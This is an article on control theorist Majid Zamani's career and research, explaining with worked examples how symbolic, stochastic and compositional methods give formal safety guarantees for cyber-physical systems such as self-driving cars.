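# Majid Zamani: career and research on control systems with formal guarantees

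## Who is Majid Zamani, and where has he worked?

Majid Zamani is a computer scientist and control theorist at the University of Colorado Boulder, where he leads the Hybrid Control Systems Lab (HyConSys). He works on software that controls physical machines, such as cars, drones and medical devices, and on methods for proving mathematically that the software will keep them safe. He trained as an electrical engineer in Iran and at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and held posts in Delft and Munich before moving to Colorado in 2019.

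The usual way to check that such software is safe is to test it in simulation and then on the road. In the University of Colorado Boulder's interview *New CS faculty Zamani wants to make self-driving cars safer* (2019), Zamani criticised this practice, saying that the core controllers of self-driving cars were "rather ad-hoc and error prone" and that companies relied on field testing alone. He did not object to machine learning for perception, such as recognising a pedestrian or a traffic sign in a camera image, but he worried about the next step, where the software decides how to steer and how much torque to request from the engine. He thought a proof was possible for that step, though he admitted that the research was not yet mature enough for industry. He was still making the case for proofs in January 2026, when he told the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich (LMU, 2026) that he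 wanted "solid theoretical proofs instead of millions of test kilometers".

### A car, an obstacle and a proof

A car that must drive itself to a loading bay without hitting anything is a cyber-physical system, meaning one in which software and physical parts interact tightly. The software, called the controller, reads the car's state (its position, heading and speed) and chooses its inputs (steering and acceleration or braking). These inputs change the car's motion, which changes what the controller reads next.

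Differential equations describe the car's continuous motion. The software works in steps. It might read the sensors ten times a second, and it may switch between modes such as cruising and braking. A system that combines continuous motion with discrete steps or switches is called a hybrid system. The foreword to a monograph by Tabuada (2009), a UCLA control theorist who later published with Zamani, gives the same definition in terms of models, combining the state machines of discrete control with the differential equations of continuous dynamics. Computer scientists have good tools for state machines, and control theorists have them for differential equations, but a proof about the car needs both sets of tools at once.

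A specification is a precise statement of what the system must do or avoid. Researchers often write it in temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. With ◇ for "at some time" and □ for "at all times", the car's task is

◇ bay ∧ □ ¬obstacle

or, in words, at some time the car is in the bay, and at all times it is clear of every obstacle. The first half is there for a reason. If the obstacles stand still, a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the second half perfectly.

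A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification under stated assumptions. It typically shows that the system's trajectory satisfies the specification for every starting state in some set X₀ and every disturbance within some bound. Testing cannot cover every case because X₀ normally contains infinitely many states.

A simple case shows how a proof can cover them all. Suppose the car heads straight for a stationary obstacle at v = 20 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by b = 5 metres per second every second, and the controller reads the gap to the obstacle every τ = 0.1 seconds. Once it brakes, the car needs v²/(2b) = 40 metres to stop. Between two readings it covers vτ = 2 metres, so the controller brakes at the first reading of 42 metres or less. If it doesn't brake, the gap is more than 42 metres, so the next reading will be more than 40. Therefore, for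 any starting gap above 40 metres, every reading up to the moment of braking is more than 40, and the car stops in time.

Suppose a supplier delivers a controller that brakes at 41.9 metres instead. Verification means checking whether a given system meets its specification, and this one does not. At a reading of 41.95 metres the car does not brake, and the next reading is 39.95 metres, which is too late. The fault is easy to miss on a test track because only about one starting distance in twenty triggers it. Ten test drives from random distances would all pass about 60% of the time.

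Synthesis constructs a controller from the specification and a model of the car rather than starting with an existing one, much as the figure of 42 metres came from the braking distance and the reading interval. In 2019 Zamani described his own field as formal synthesis. Its attraction is that it produces a proof along with the controller, whereas verifying a finished product may show only that it doesn't meet its specification.

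The arithmetic was easy because the car drove in a straight line at one speed. Once it can steer, its position changes with the sine and cosine of its heading, and the shapes of the obstacles matter. Nobody can then work out by hand from which states the car can still reach the bay safely. Much of Zamani's research is about getting a computer to work this out while still proving that the result is correct.

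A formal guarantee also depends on its model. On an icy road, the same brakes might slow the car by only 2.5 metres per second every second. The car then needs 80 metres to stop, and the proof no longer applies, even though it contains no mistake. Zamani acknowledged this in the University of Colorado Boulder interview. He conceded that a solution may turn out to be partly wrong in practice, and promised safety only "given the appropriate modeling assumptions". This is a weaker guarantee than "the car cannot crash", but the assumptions are written down, so an engineer can check them against the road.

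### From Isfahan to Munich

Zamani earned a B.Sc. from Isfahan University of Technology in 2005 and an M.Sc. from Sharif University of Technology in 2007, both in electrical engineering. The earliest journal papers in his *Publications*, from 2007 to 2009, are conventional control engineering. He worked with N. Sadati and M. Karimi-Ghartemani on variants of the PID controller, a standard industrial device that computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. One design was for a voltage regulator. They chose the settings by particle swarm optimisation, a search in which many candidate solutions gradually move towards the best ones found so far. Such a search can find a very good controller, but on its own it doesn't prove how the controller will behave in every case.

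He then moved to UCLA, where he completed a Ph.D. in electrical engineering and an M.A. in mathematics, both in 2012. His dissertation is titled *Control of cyber-physical systems using incremental properties of physical systems*. An incremental property describes how two trajectories of the same system behave relative to each other, such as whether two cars that start in slightly different places and receive the same inputs get closer together or farther apart.

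The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Majid Zamani* lists Rupak Majumdar and Jason Speyer as his advisers. It does not list Tabuada, who might seem the obvious candidate as Zamani's co-author on journal papers of 2011 and 2012. The project invites corrections from its users, so its entry is weaker evidence than the dissertation would be, but it fits with the papers that Zamani and Majumdar published together in 2012 and 2013.

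From September 2012 to December 2013, Zamani was a postdoctoral researcher at the Delft Center for Systems and Control, part of Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. He then spent a few months as an assistant professor in Delft's Design Engineering department, a post that most of his short biographies omit. His biography in *CAREER*, the public summary of one of his American grants, gives April 2014 as the end of this post, while Technical University of Munich's *Prof. Dr. Majid Zamani* gives May. He started in Munich in May, so the two dates probably describe the same move.

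Zamani was an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the Technical University of Munich until January 2019, at W2, the middle of the three German professorial grades. He led the Hybrid Control Systems Group there. Technical University of Munich's *Research* lists the group's topics, including systems with random behaviour, controllers that communicate over a network, and "information-based control", which deals with how much data a controller needs. The group taught ordinary control theory and nonlinear systems as well as more specialised courses, including a formal methods laboratory and a course on the formal synthesis of embedded systems, according to Technical University of Munich's *Teaching*.

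By the end of this period, Zamani and nine other principal investigators had won about €6 million for a research training group on the continuous verification of cyber-physical systems, Technical University of Munich's *News* reported. The money came from the DFG, the German Research Foundation, which also funded a joint project on very large networks by Zamani and Fabian Wirth of the University of Passau.

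### Boulder, with a foot in Munich

Zamani joined Boulder's computer science department as an assistant professor on 7 January 2019. He changed departments as well as countries, since his Munich post and all his degrees had been in electrical engineering or mathematics. He said a main reason for the move was the chance to collaborate, as he already knew several people there in his area and had worked with them on other projects.

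The university's regents approved his tenure on 23 June 2022, effective 15 August, according to CU Connections' *Tenure list* (2022). Tenure at American universities usually comes with promotion from assistant to associate professor, so he was most likely promoted at the same time. University of Colorado Boulder's *Associate Professor Majid Zamani wins second grant from EU* (2024) shows that he held the new rank by January 2024.

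He kept a tie to Munich by also taking up a visiting professorship in 2019 at LMU, the city's other large university. DFG's *Professor Dr. Majid Zamani* lists him in the Software and Computational Systems Lab of LMU's computer science institute. The European Research Council (2026) lists LMU as the host of his newest grant, for lane-change software. He also holds a current DFG grant on opacity, the property that an outside observer cannot work out a system's secrets from what it reveals.

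Zamani has also served as Co-Associate Chair for Graduate Education in Boulder, according to an earlier version of his staff profile, University of Colorado Boulder's *Majid Zamani*. A later version lists him as on sabbatical for the 2025–26 academic year. On his home page, he describes himself as an associate professor at Boulder and already lists a grant from 2026. The page doesn't mention a move, but he may have written it during the sabbatical, so it is only modest evidence about the months since.

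His awards include a Starting Grant (2018) and two Proof of Concept Grants (2023 and 2026) from the European Research Council. The US National Science Foundation gave him a CAREER award in 2022, and a year later the IEEE Control Systems Society chose a paper that he had co-written for its George S. Axelby Outstanding Paper Award.

### The lab and the teaching

HyConSys continues the work of the Munich group under nearly the same name. The University of Colorado Boulder describes it, in *Majid Zamani, Assistant Professor in the Computer Science Department*, as a team that draws on control theory and computer science to design autonomous systems with formal guarantees on their behaviour. When he arrived, Zamani said he wanted to push the research towards application, and planned to try the methods on a physical car fitted with sensors.

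Zamani's papers are the best public record of the people he works with. A. Lavaei, whom the Munich group presented as a member when he was a finalist for a young author award, kept publishing with Zamani for years after the move. V. Murali and A. Trivedi have co-written many papers with him since 2022, and A. Nadali joined them on several. Some of his regular collaborators, such as M. Caccamo in Munich, are outside the lab and run their own groups. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists one doctoral student for Zamani, Pushpak Jagtap, which is probably an undercount because he has led a group since 2014.

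His main on-campus course was Theoretical Foundations of Autonomous Systems, which he taught every autumn from 2019 to 2023. It covered modelling, verification and synthesis, with applications to cars and medical devices. He has also taught subjects well outside his research, including linear algebra and, from 2023 to 2025, advanced data science.

Since 2024 he has taught much of the material from the autonomous systems course in three shorter online courses on Coursera. The University of Colorado Boulder's course descriptions follow the same order as the car example. *Modeling of Autonomous Systems* covers how to describe the machine, using differential equations, automata (state machines) or hybrids of the two. *Requirement Specifications for Autonomous Systems* covers how to state what the machine must do, using temporal logic and Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read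 an endless sequence of events and accept it if they pass through a designated state infinitely often. A requirement such as "keep returning to the loading bay" needs a tool like this, because no finite stretch of driving can show whether the car has met it.

*Verification and Synthesis of Autonomous Systems* then teaches several methods of proof. One is reachability analysis, which computes every state the car could reach and checks that the car touches no obstacle in any of them. Another is the barrier certificate, a function of the state whose values prove that no trajectory from the initial set enters the unsafe set. The course ends with methods for designing controllers. The university lists Zamani as primary instructor of all three courses through spring 2026, a period that includes his sabbatical year.

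Zamani linked his teaching to his research in the plan for his National Science Foundation grant, which runs from 2022 to 2027. He committed to developing courses that start with the theory of control and discrete systems and progress to working hardware and software. Students would use the project's test platforms. He also planned to recruit engineering students who are the first in their families to attend university, through Boulder's outreach programmes, and have them work on the same platforms.

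## What did he contribute to symbolic control at UCLA?

At UCLA, Zamani worked on symbolic control, a form of synthesis that replaces a machine's differential equations with a symbolic model. This model is a finite-state approximation with a known error bound. Computer scientists already had algorithms for winning games on finite graphs, and these algorithms can solve the control problem if the approximation is good enough.

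His main result there was that such models exist for a much wider class of machines than earlier theorems had covered, including machines in which small errors grow. He was the first of the paper's four authors. His coauthors Giordano Pola, of the University of L'Aquila, and Paulo Tabuada had proved the earlier theorems. The other coauthor, Manuel Mazo, was the lead author of the software that did the computing.

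### From differential equations to a game

For the car that has to reach a loading bay, the computer first replaces continuous time with steps of τ seconds. It uses the car's state only at those steps and holds the inputs constant in between, as a digital controller does anyway.

It then lays a grid with spacing η over the states and another with spacing μ over the inputs. A grid state for the car is a position and a heading. If the car stays inside a bounded region D, there are finitely many grid states.

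The third step connects the grid states. For each grid state x and grid input u, the computer calculates where the car would be after τ seconds, a point written ξ(τ). This point rarely falls on the grid, and the real car probably didn't start exactly at x. The computer therefore draws a transition, an arrow labelled u, from x to every grid state that the car might be near at the end. If any of these arrows would leave D, the computer removes u from the choices at x.

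The result is a finite graph, on which the computer solves a game. The controller picks an input, then an imagined opponent picks which of that input's arrows the car follows. To find the states from which the controller can force the car into the bay, the computer starts with the grid states in the bay. It repeatedly adds any state outside the obstacles that has an input whose arrows all lead into the set collected so far, until there are none left to add. That input becomes the controller's move in that state. Pola and Tabuada (2007), in *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems*, had used this kind of game for systems with disturbances, such as wind, where the opponent picks the disturbance. In Zamani's work there is no disturbance, and the opponent's choices represent the uncertainty from rounding.

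Finally, the controller runs on the real car. Every τ seconds it reads the car's state, finds a nearby grid state and applies the input chosen for it. The proof holds for the real car only if the arrows cover everything the car can do and the rounding errors do not build up from one step to the next.

### Why the earlier theorems needed stability

Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately Bisimilar Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems*, kept the errors under control by assuming incremental stability, meaning that any two trajectories under the same input converge. If the trajectories start a distance r apart, their distance after time t is at most β(r, t), where β shrinks to zero as t grows. A slightly stronger version of the assumption also bounds the effect of a difference in inputs by a function γ. The model then needs arrows only to grid states within η/2 of ξ(τ), and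 it is accurate to within ε for ever if

β(ε, τ) + γ(μ) + η/2 ≤ ε

The left side adds what remains of an earlier error of ε after one step, the effect of rounding the input, and the error from rounding the new state. If the total is at most ε, the error is still at most ε when the next step begins.

Their example was a pendulum with friction, for which β(r, t) = 6.17e^(−2.08t)r. Over a two-second step, an error of 0.25 shrinks to about 0.024, so the state grid can be very coarse. Twenty-five states were enough, although the input grid had about 20,000 values.

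The inequality can't hold if errors grow. In the system ẋ = x, the distance between two trajectories is multiplied by e^τ at every step, so β(ε, τ) alone is more than ε. The inequality also fails for cars, a less extreme case. If two cars with different headings receive the same steering and speed, both turn through the same angle, so the difference between their headings stays the same.

### Putting the error into the arrows

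Zamani, Pola and colleagues (2010), in *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems Without Stability Assumptions*, replaced stability with a condition that they named incremental forward completeness. Let ξ and ξ′ be trajectories from starting states x and x′ under inputs v and v′. The condition is that

‖ξ(t) − ξ′(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x − x′‖, t) + γ(‖v − v′‖, t)

where the distance between two states is the largest difference in any coordinate. The first term bounds the effect of the initial gap and the second the effect of the gap between the inputs. This looks almost the same as incremental stability, but β no longer has to shrink. It can grow with time, even exponentially, so ẋ = x qualifies with β(r, t) = e^t r. The condition only limits how fast trajectories separate.

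This requirement is mild because, as long as the trajectories of a smooth system stay in a bounded region, the gap between two of them under the same input grows no faster than e^(Lt) for some constant L. Zamani could therefore promise finite models for "any smooth control systems" in the abstract of a talk at Caltech, *Guest Lecture, CDS 140B, Spring 2011*.

The new rule draws an arrow from x to x′ under the input u whenever

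‖ξ(τ) − x′‖ ≤ β(θ, τ) + γ(μ, τ) + η

Here θ is a design parameter. The theorem holds for any desired precision ε with η ≤ ε ≤ θ, provided that the input grid is fine enough to cover the input set. Under these conditions, the model can match every move of the real system, observed every τ seconds, to within ε. The real system can also use any input chosen in the model, and wherever it ends up, one of the model's arrows for that input leads to within ε of that state. This second property allows a controller designed for the model to be used on the real system.

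To prove the second half, suppose the real state is within ε of the grid state x, and both receive the input u. After τ seconds the two trajectories are at most β(ε, τ) apart, which is no more than β(θ, τ). Some grid state x′ lies within η of the new real state. By the triangle inequality, x′ is within β(θ, τ) + η of ξ(τ), so there is an arrow from x to x′. Since η ≤ ε, the real state is also within ε of x′, and the same argument applies to the next step.

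The error doesn't accumulate because the controller picks a new grid state at every step. Under the stability assumption, old errors died out on their own. Without it, the model needs extra transitions to account for them, and each extra transition gives the opponent another possible move.

The relation that carries controllers back holds in one direction only, because the rule allows for the worst error in every coordinate at once. Every real outcome has an arrow, but some arrows match no real outcome. A controller that wins against all the arrows therefore works on the real system. If no controller wins, the real system may still have one, because the opponent may have won with moves that the real system never makes. In the stable case the relation holds in both directions, so Pola and colleagues could say that a controller exists for the original system if and only if one exists for the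 model, up to the chosen precision.

Other researchers also had methods that did not require stability. Zamani and his co-authors credited Gunther Reissig with a 2009 method that also covers a wide class of systems and estimates the reachable states more tightly, but needs short sampling times. Their own method works for any sampling time but gives a looser estimate. Some other methods handled only special classes of equations or required the exact set of reachable states, which is usually hard to compute. The six-page journal version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in July 2012, according to *Publications*.

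### The car, with numbers

Zamani and colleagues tried the method on a car that has to drive to a small square, avoid several obstacles on the way and then stay in the square. The inputs are the speed of the rear wheels and the steering angle, each between −1 and 1. The state consists of two position coordinates and a heading, in the region

D = [0, 10] × [0, 10] × [−π, π]

They chose η = θ = ε = 0.2 and τ = 0.3, and put the inputs on a grid with spacing 0.3.

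With these choices, the model has 51 × 51 × 31 = 80,631 grid states, because there are 51 multiples of 0.2 between 0 and 10, and 31 between −π and π. Each input has seven possible values, from −0.9 to 0.9, so there are 49 combinations. The controller may use only these 49, so no input needs rounding and the γ term drops out of the rule.

For this car, β(r, t) = (1 + 1.267t)r. The figure 1.267 is the highest speed of the point on the car that the equations track. If two cars' headings differ by r, their velocities differ by at most 1.267r, and the gap between their positions grows at most at that rate. The radius within which the rule draws arrows is

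β(0.2, 0.3) + 0.2 = 1.380 × 0.2 + 0.2 ≈ 0.476

An interval of twice this length, 0.952, contains 4 or 5 grid points with spacing 0.2, so with three coordinates, each input leads to between 64 and 125 possible successors. The whole graph has a few hundred million arrows.

A radius of 0.476 is large for this car, which with these inputs can travel at most about 0.32 and turn at most 0.34 radians in one step. Every grid state is therefore among its own successors, whatever the input. The opponent can keep the car in place forever, so the computer never finds a state outside the square from which the controller wins. A real car could drive to the square, so the opponent would be winning with impossible moves.

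Yet Zamani and colleagues found a controller and plotted a drive that starts near one corner of D and reaches the square without touching an obstacle. Their theorem also holds for any other over-approximation of the reachable states, so the software presumably used a tighter one than the printed rule gives.

The software was Pessoa, a toolbox from Tabuada's laboratory at UCLA. Mazo, Davitian and Tabuada (2010) presented it in *PESSOA*, which Zamani did not co-author. Borri (2017), in *Formal Methods for the Control of Large-scale Networked Nonlinear Systems*, describes a similar example in which Pessoa's approximation widens the target by only η/2. This is consistent with the software rounding to the nearest grid point, which here gives an error of at most 0.1 per coordinate. The radius would then be about 0.238, and the car's fastest moves would take it clear of its starting point.

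A designer has to allow for the real car being up to 0.2 away from the grid state in each coordinate. The theorem also covers the car only at the sampling times, so it could clip the corner of an obstacle between them. To rule that out, the designer would have to thicken the obstacles before solving the game.

### The cost of a finer grid

If the designer halves η to 0.1 to double the precision, the grid has 101 × 101 × 63 = 642,663 states, about eight times as many as before. If θ and ε are halved as well, each input still leads to 4 or 5 grid points per coordinate, so the number of arrows also grows about eightfold.

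The factor is eight because the car has three state variables and the number of grid points doubles for each. With n variables the factor is 2ⁿ. Even a coarse grid becomes impractical as variables are added, because six variables with 50 points each give more than 15 billion states.

Pessoa eases the problem by storing the graph in compressed form. According to Borri, it represents the arrows as a true-or-false function of x, u and x′, stored in a binary decision diagram, a data structure that a computer can work on without unpacking it. The savings depend on how regular the graph is, and compression does not slow the growth in the number of grid states.

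Zamani and colleagues named "the size of the computed abstractions" as the current limitation of the approach. They suggested building only the parts of the model that the controller needs, or using a grid that is finer in some places than in others. His later compositional methods address the same problem by modeling the parts of a large system separately.

### Making a system stable first

Symbolic models of incrementally stable systems can have fewer arrows and give conclusive answers, so it can be worth making a system incrementally stable before building its model. An inner controller makes the system's trajectories converge toward each other, and the symbolic model then describes the system with that controller running. Most design methods of the time provided only ordinary stability, in which trajectories approach one equilibrium or one particular trajectory. For nonlinear systems,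 this does not ensure that all trajectories approach each other.

Zamani and Tabuada (2010), in *Backstepping Design for Incremental Stability*, adapted a standard technique to fill this gap. Backstepping applies to systems whose variables form a chain:

ẋ₁ = h₁(x₁) + g₁(x₁)x₂

ẋ₂ = h₂(x₁, x₂) + g₂(x₁, x₂)x₃

and so on, until the real input u appears in the last equation. None of the functions gᵢ may be zero in the region of interest.

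Their example, an electrical generator connected to a large grid, has three variables. The input changes the voltage x₃, the voltage affects the rotor's speed x₂, and the speed changes an angle x₁ through ẋ₁ = x₂. If an engineer could set the speed directly, the choice x₂ = −x₁ would make any two angle trajectories converge like e^(−t). The engineer can't do that, but can work out which voltage would drive the speed towards −x₁, and then which input would produce that voltage. The method takes one such step for each variable, and along the way it constructs a distance d in which all trajectories converge:

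d(ξ(t), ξ′(t)) ≤ e^(−λt/2) d(x, x′) + (2/λ)‖v − v′‖

The designer can choose any positive λ, and v and v′ are now the inputs left for a second controller. Earlier backstepping methods covered a narrower class of systems, and only when both trajectories receive the same input.

The generator's control law divides by the sine of the angle δ₀ + x₁, where δ₀ is the angle's operating value, so the required input can become very large when the angle is near zero. A real amplifier has a limited range, and the proof no longer applies once the required input exceeds that range.

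In *Backstepping Controller Synthesis and Characterizations of Incremental Stability*, Zamani, van de Wouw and Majumdar (2012) extended the method to a larger class of systems, including some whose equations are not smooth. They also combined the two approaches. They used backstepping to make an unstable system incrementally stable, then built a finite model of the stabilised system and used it to synthesise a second controller for a logical specification.

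## How did he extend the method to random and very large systems in Delft and Munich?

Zamani's symbolic models from UCLA described machines that move exactly as their equations predict, and the models' grids became too big to compute for systems with more than a handful of variables. He began working on random systems in Delft, where he worked with Alessandro Abate, and turned mainly to very large systems in Munich.

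### Guarantees when the outcome is random

Gusts of wind and electrical noise push a machine off its course by an amount that nobody knows in advance. Zamani, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2013), in *Symbolic control of stochastic systems via approximately bisimilar finite abstractions*, described such a machine by a stochastic differential equation:

dξ = f(ξ, v) dt + σ(ξ) dW

The first term is the ordinary motion under the input v. The second adds noise from a Brownian motion W, and the size of the noise can depend on the state. His coauthors included Rupak Majumdar, Abate and John Lygeros, and the journal version appeared in November 2014. Finite models with a known error already existed for random systems, but only for those without inputs, so nobody could use them to design a controller.

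No useful bound holds for every single run of a system like this, because a rare series of large kicks can carry it far from any plan. The paper therefore bounds an average. If x is the real state and x̂ the state of the model, the guarantee (in its most common form) is that

√E[‖x − x̂‖²] ≤ ε

at every sampling time, where E is the average over all possible runs.

To get this bound, Zamani and his co-authors again assumed incremental stability, which here means that two trajectories with the same inputs and the same noise converge on average. The main theorem also requires the noise to vanish at the machine's resting state, so it covers noise that grows with the motion but not gusts that shake a machine at rest.

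The symbolic model itself contains no randomness. The computer builds it from the noise-free equation, and the noise appears only in the condition on the precision:

(β(ε^q, τ) + γ(μ))^(1/q) + h(τ)^(1/q) + η ≤ ε

Here q is 2 for the root-mean-square distance above. The new term h(τ) bounds the average gap, raised to the power q, that noise creates between a noisy and a noise-free trajectory in one step. It doesn't depend on the grid, so for a given sampling time, refining the grid can't reduce ε below a certain level.

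In the paper's first example, a pendulum with a three-second sampling time, the lower limit on ε is 0.078. Choosing ε = 0.085 required a spacing of 0.0033 and gave 370,881 states. Building the model took 4.8 hours on a laptop, and finding a controller took another three seconds. The pendulum had to swing to an angle between 0.48 and 0.58 radians, then to the same range on the other side, then return to the first range and stay there. Across 100 runs, its root-mean-square distance from the targets was well below 0.085.

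Markov's inequality converts the average distance into a probability for a single moment. If the average distance is at most 0.085 radians, the chance that the distance reaches 0.28 is at most 0.085/0.28, or about 30%. So when the model is in the first target, the real pendulum is within 0.28 radians of that target with a probability of at least about 70%. This guarantee is weak because the target, originally 0.1 radians wide, now runs from 0.20 to 0.86. For the whole task, Zamani and colleagues reported a probability of at least 70% over 27 seconds with the targets widened by 0.31 radians, and that bound weakens over longer periods.

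The second example, an electric motor, has the same weakness. Its current had to stay between −0.25 and 0.25, but the precision was ε = 1, four times the limit. The motor did much better than that in 100 test runs, but the proof covers only ε = 1.

### One model for each part

Suppose a system has ten variables with 50 grid points each. A single grid over all ten variables has 50¹⁰ states, or about 98 quadrillion. If each variable belongs to a separate part of the system, ten separate grids have only 500 states in total. A compositional method builds a small model of each part and proves that together the models describe the whole system to within a known error.

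Counting only the states slightly overstates the saving, because each part also responds to its neighbours. If a part has two neighbours, the computer has to consider 50 × 50 combinations of their values for each of the part's own 50 states. That makes 125,000 cases per control input, or 1.25 million for all ten parts, which a computer can still handle easily.

The controllers also have to be designed separately, since a search over the combined model would again involve 50¹⁰ states. Separate design works only if the specification can be divided into a requirement for each part. For example, "keep every room warm" can be divided into one requirement per room, but a limit on the building's total power use is harder to divide.

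The main danger is that the parts amplify one another's errors. Rounding in one model gives its neighbour a slightly wrong input, and the neighbour's error then comes back to the first. Zamani and Abdalla Swikir, a doctoral student in Munich from 2016, ruled this out with a small-gain condition in *Compositional Synthesis of Finite Abstractions for Networks of Systems* (2018).

With two parts and linear gains, the bounds on the errors e₁ and e₂ change at each step as follows:

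e₁ → max(s e₁, g₁₂ e₂, r)

e₂ → max(s e₂, g₂₁ e₁, r)

Here r is the new rounding error and s is less than 1, so the old errors in each part would shrink over time if that part were left alone. The gain g₁₂ measures how strongly an error in the second part affects the first, and g₂₁ measures the reverse. The condition is g₁₂ g₂₁ < 1.

With r = 0.1, g₁₂ = 0.5 and g₂₁ = 1.5, the product of the gains is 0.75, so the condition holds. An error of 0.1 in the first part allows 0.15 in the second, which allows only 0.075 back in the first, so the bounds settle at 0.1 and 0.15. One gain may be above 1 if the other is small enough to keep the product below 1. If g₁₂ is 0.8 instead, the product is 1.2. An error of 0.1 in the first part then allows 0.15 in the second, which allows 0.12 in the first, and the bounds grow by 20% each time around the loop. The real errors might still stay small, but this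 method can no longer prove it.

For larger networks, the same must hold around every loop of parts. The gains can also be functions rather than numbers. For example, one part may respond to the square root of its neighbour's error, while the neighbour responds to the square of the first part's error. Earlier conditions could not handle this pair because they needed nearly linear gains. Swikir and Zamani could handle it because the square and the square root combine into a linear function.

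Their main example is a ring of 1,000 heated rooms that have to stay between 19 and 21 degrees. A grid spacing of 0.01 degrees gives each room about 200 states in that range. On an ordinary PC, a room's model took 0.048 seconds to build and its controller 0.001 seconds to find. Each controller relies on the neighbouring rooms staying in the range too. The reasoning is not circular, because the temperatures at each step depend only on those at the step before.

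At each step, a room keeps at most 5.5% of its own error and takes on 45% of the error of each of its two neighbours. So if no room's error is above e, none is above 0.955e after the next step, before any new rounding error is added. This holds whether the ring has three rooms or 1,000.

The example is an easy control problem, though. The heaters accept any setting from 0 to 0.6. If every heater stays at 0.35 and all rooms start between 19 and 21 degrees, then by the paper's equations, every room will be between 19.07 and 20.93 degrees one step later and will stay between 19 and 21 degrees from then on. The example is therefore good evidence that the computation scales, but it provides little evidence about how the method handles hard specifications.

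### When large gains do no harm

A small-gain condition looks at how strongly the parts affect each other and ignores the direction of the effect. Consider

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 3x₂

ẋ₂ = −x₂ − 3x₁

Both gains are 3 and their product is 9, so the condition fails badly. But let e₁ and e₂ be the differences between two trajectories. The rate of change of e₁² + e₂² is

−2e₁² + 6e₁e₂ − 2e₂² − 6e₁e₂ = −2(e₁² + e₂²)

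The cross terms cancel and the errors die out. They would do so with any number in place of 3.

Zamani and Arcak (2016), in *Compositional abstraction for networks of control systems*, used such cancellation through dissipativity theory, which treats the parts as if they were exchanging energy. Each part has a storage function that measures the gap between the part and its model. This function shrinks, apart from a term for what the part exchanges with its neighbours. If the exchange terms can be weighted so that their sum over the whole network is never positive, the weighted sum of the storage functions bounds the network's error.

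This approach helps most when the connections have a favourable pattern, such as the opposite signs above, or when the network is large. Small-gain conditions generally depend on the size of the network, so they can fail as parts are added. In Zamani and Murat Arcak's example, the dissipativity condition put no limit on the gains or the number of parts.

Their models were still continuous systems, though possibly with fewer variables. Swikir, Girard and Zamani (2017) applied the idea to finite models in *From dissipativity theory to compositional synthesis of symbolic models*. The drawback of this method is that the errors of the parts add up, whereas in the later small-gain result only the largest error counts. When Swikir and Zamani compared the two methods on the ring of rooms and on a fully connected network, the small-gain method gave a tighter error bound in both.

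### Infinitely many subsystems

Zamani's most decorated paper is about infinite networks. In *A Lyapunov-based small-gain theorem for infinite networks*, Kawan, Mironchenko and colleagues (2019) gave a practical reason for studying them. A controller for a platoon of self-driving vehicles can work for any finite number of vehicles, yet the platoon can settle more and more slowly as vehicles join, and stability is lost in the limit of infinitely many vehicles. An infinite network can also be used as a conservative model of a very large network whose exact size is unknown.

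The theorem concerns exponential input-to-state stability. A network has this property if its state shrinks at least as fast as some e^(−at), apart from an error that depends on the size of the outside disturbances. Each subsystem i needs a Lyapunov function Vᵢ, which measures how far the subsystem is from rest and satisfies

V̇ᵢ ≤ −λᵢVᵢ + Σⱼ γᵢⱼVⱼ + (a term for outside inputs)

The number λᵢ is the rate at which the subsystem settles on its own, and γᵢⱼ is the influence of subsystem j. The ratios γᵢⱼ/λᵢ form an infinite matrix Ψ, which the authors call the gain operator. If its spectral radius is below 1,

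r(Ψ) < 1

then the whole network is exponentially input-to-state stable.

The spectral radius is the long-run factor by which repeated application of Ψ can enlarge a vector. It equals the limit of ‖Ψⁿ‖^(1/n) as n grows. With two subsystems, it is the square root of the product of the two ratios, so the condition is again that the product must be below 1.

The proof combines the functions Vᵢ into one weighted sum. For a finite network, the Perron–Frobenius theorem on matrices with non-negative entries gives the weights. The known versions for infinite networks needed an extra assumption that these networks may not satisfy, so the authors proved their own lemma. The weights have to stay between two positive constants, or the sum could fail to account for subsystems with large i.

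Some conditions that hold automatically in a finite network have to be assumed in an infinite one. One is that all subsystems share a positive minimum settling rate. In the network ẋᵢ = −xᵢ/i + u, every subsystem is stable, but the hundredth takes a hundred times as long to settle as the first, and no positive minimum rate holds for all of them. The total influence of any one subsystem on the others must also stay below a common limit.

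The main applied example is a road network divided into infinitely many cells, with traffic lights at some of the entrances. Each cell passes a share c of its outgoing traffic to each of at most two other cells, with c below 0.5. If all cells have the same length and speed, the condition printed in the paper can be met only for c below 0.25. This limit comes from the choice of Vᵢ, which measures each cell by the square of its traffic density. With the absolute value instead, an option mentioned in another example, the spectral radius is at most 2c, so every c below 0.5 meets the condition.

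The mathematics also requires the sum of the squares of all the inputs to be finite, so only finitely many lights in the example's infinite network can be green at once. Kawan and colleagues left open the case in which each input is only bounded, as well as subsystems that settle more slowly than exponentially. They also had no general, efficient way to check r(Ψ) < 1, although the check is often manageable for networks with a repeating pattern. The theorem proves only stability and does not produce a controller or a symbolic model, which Zamani pursued for infinite networks in a separate paper with S. Liu and Navid Noroozi.

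The journal version appeared in 2021, and Zamani's *Publications* marks it as the paper that won the Axelby award.

### Grants and software

Zamani left the Technical University of Munich a year after winning a European Research Council (ERC) Starting Grant, AutoCPS. ERC grants need a host in the European Union or an associated country, so he could not simply take the money to Colorado. The prize-winning paper acknowledges AutoCPS and gives his affiliations as Boulder and LMU, so LMU most likely became the host. Two of his co-authors, Christoph Kawan and Noroozi, were also at LMU by 2020, funded by the German Research Foundation. His 2023 Proof of Concept Grant came from a scheme that helps researchers turn the results of earlier ERC projects into something usable.

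Much of the Munich work also went into software. Zamani and Matthias Rungger wrote SCOTS, a tool for building symbolic models and controllers, which was used for the room temperatures. Later tools dealt with more specialised problems, such as controllers that communicate over a network (SENSE, 2018). AMYTISS, which Zamani developed with A. Lavaei, M. Khaled and S. Soudjani, designs controllers for large random systems by splitting the computation among many processors. It won the award for best poster or demonstration at HSCC 2020, the main conference on hybrid systems.

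## What has he worked on in Boulder, and why did he turn to data?

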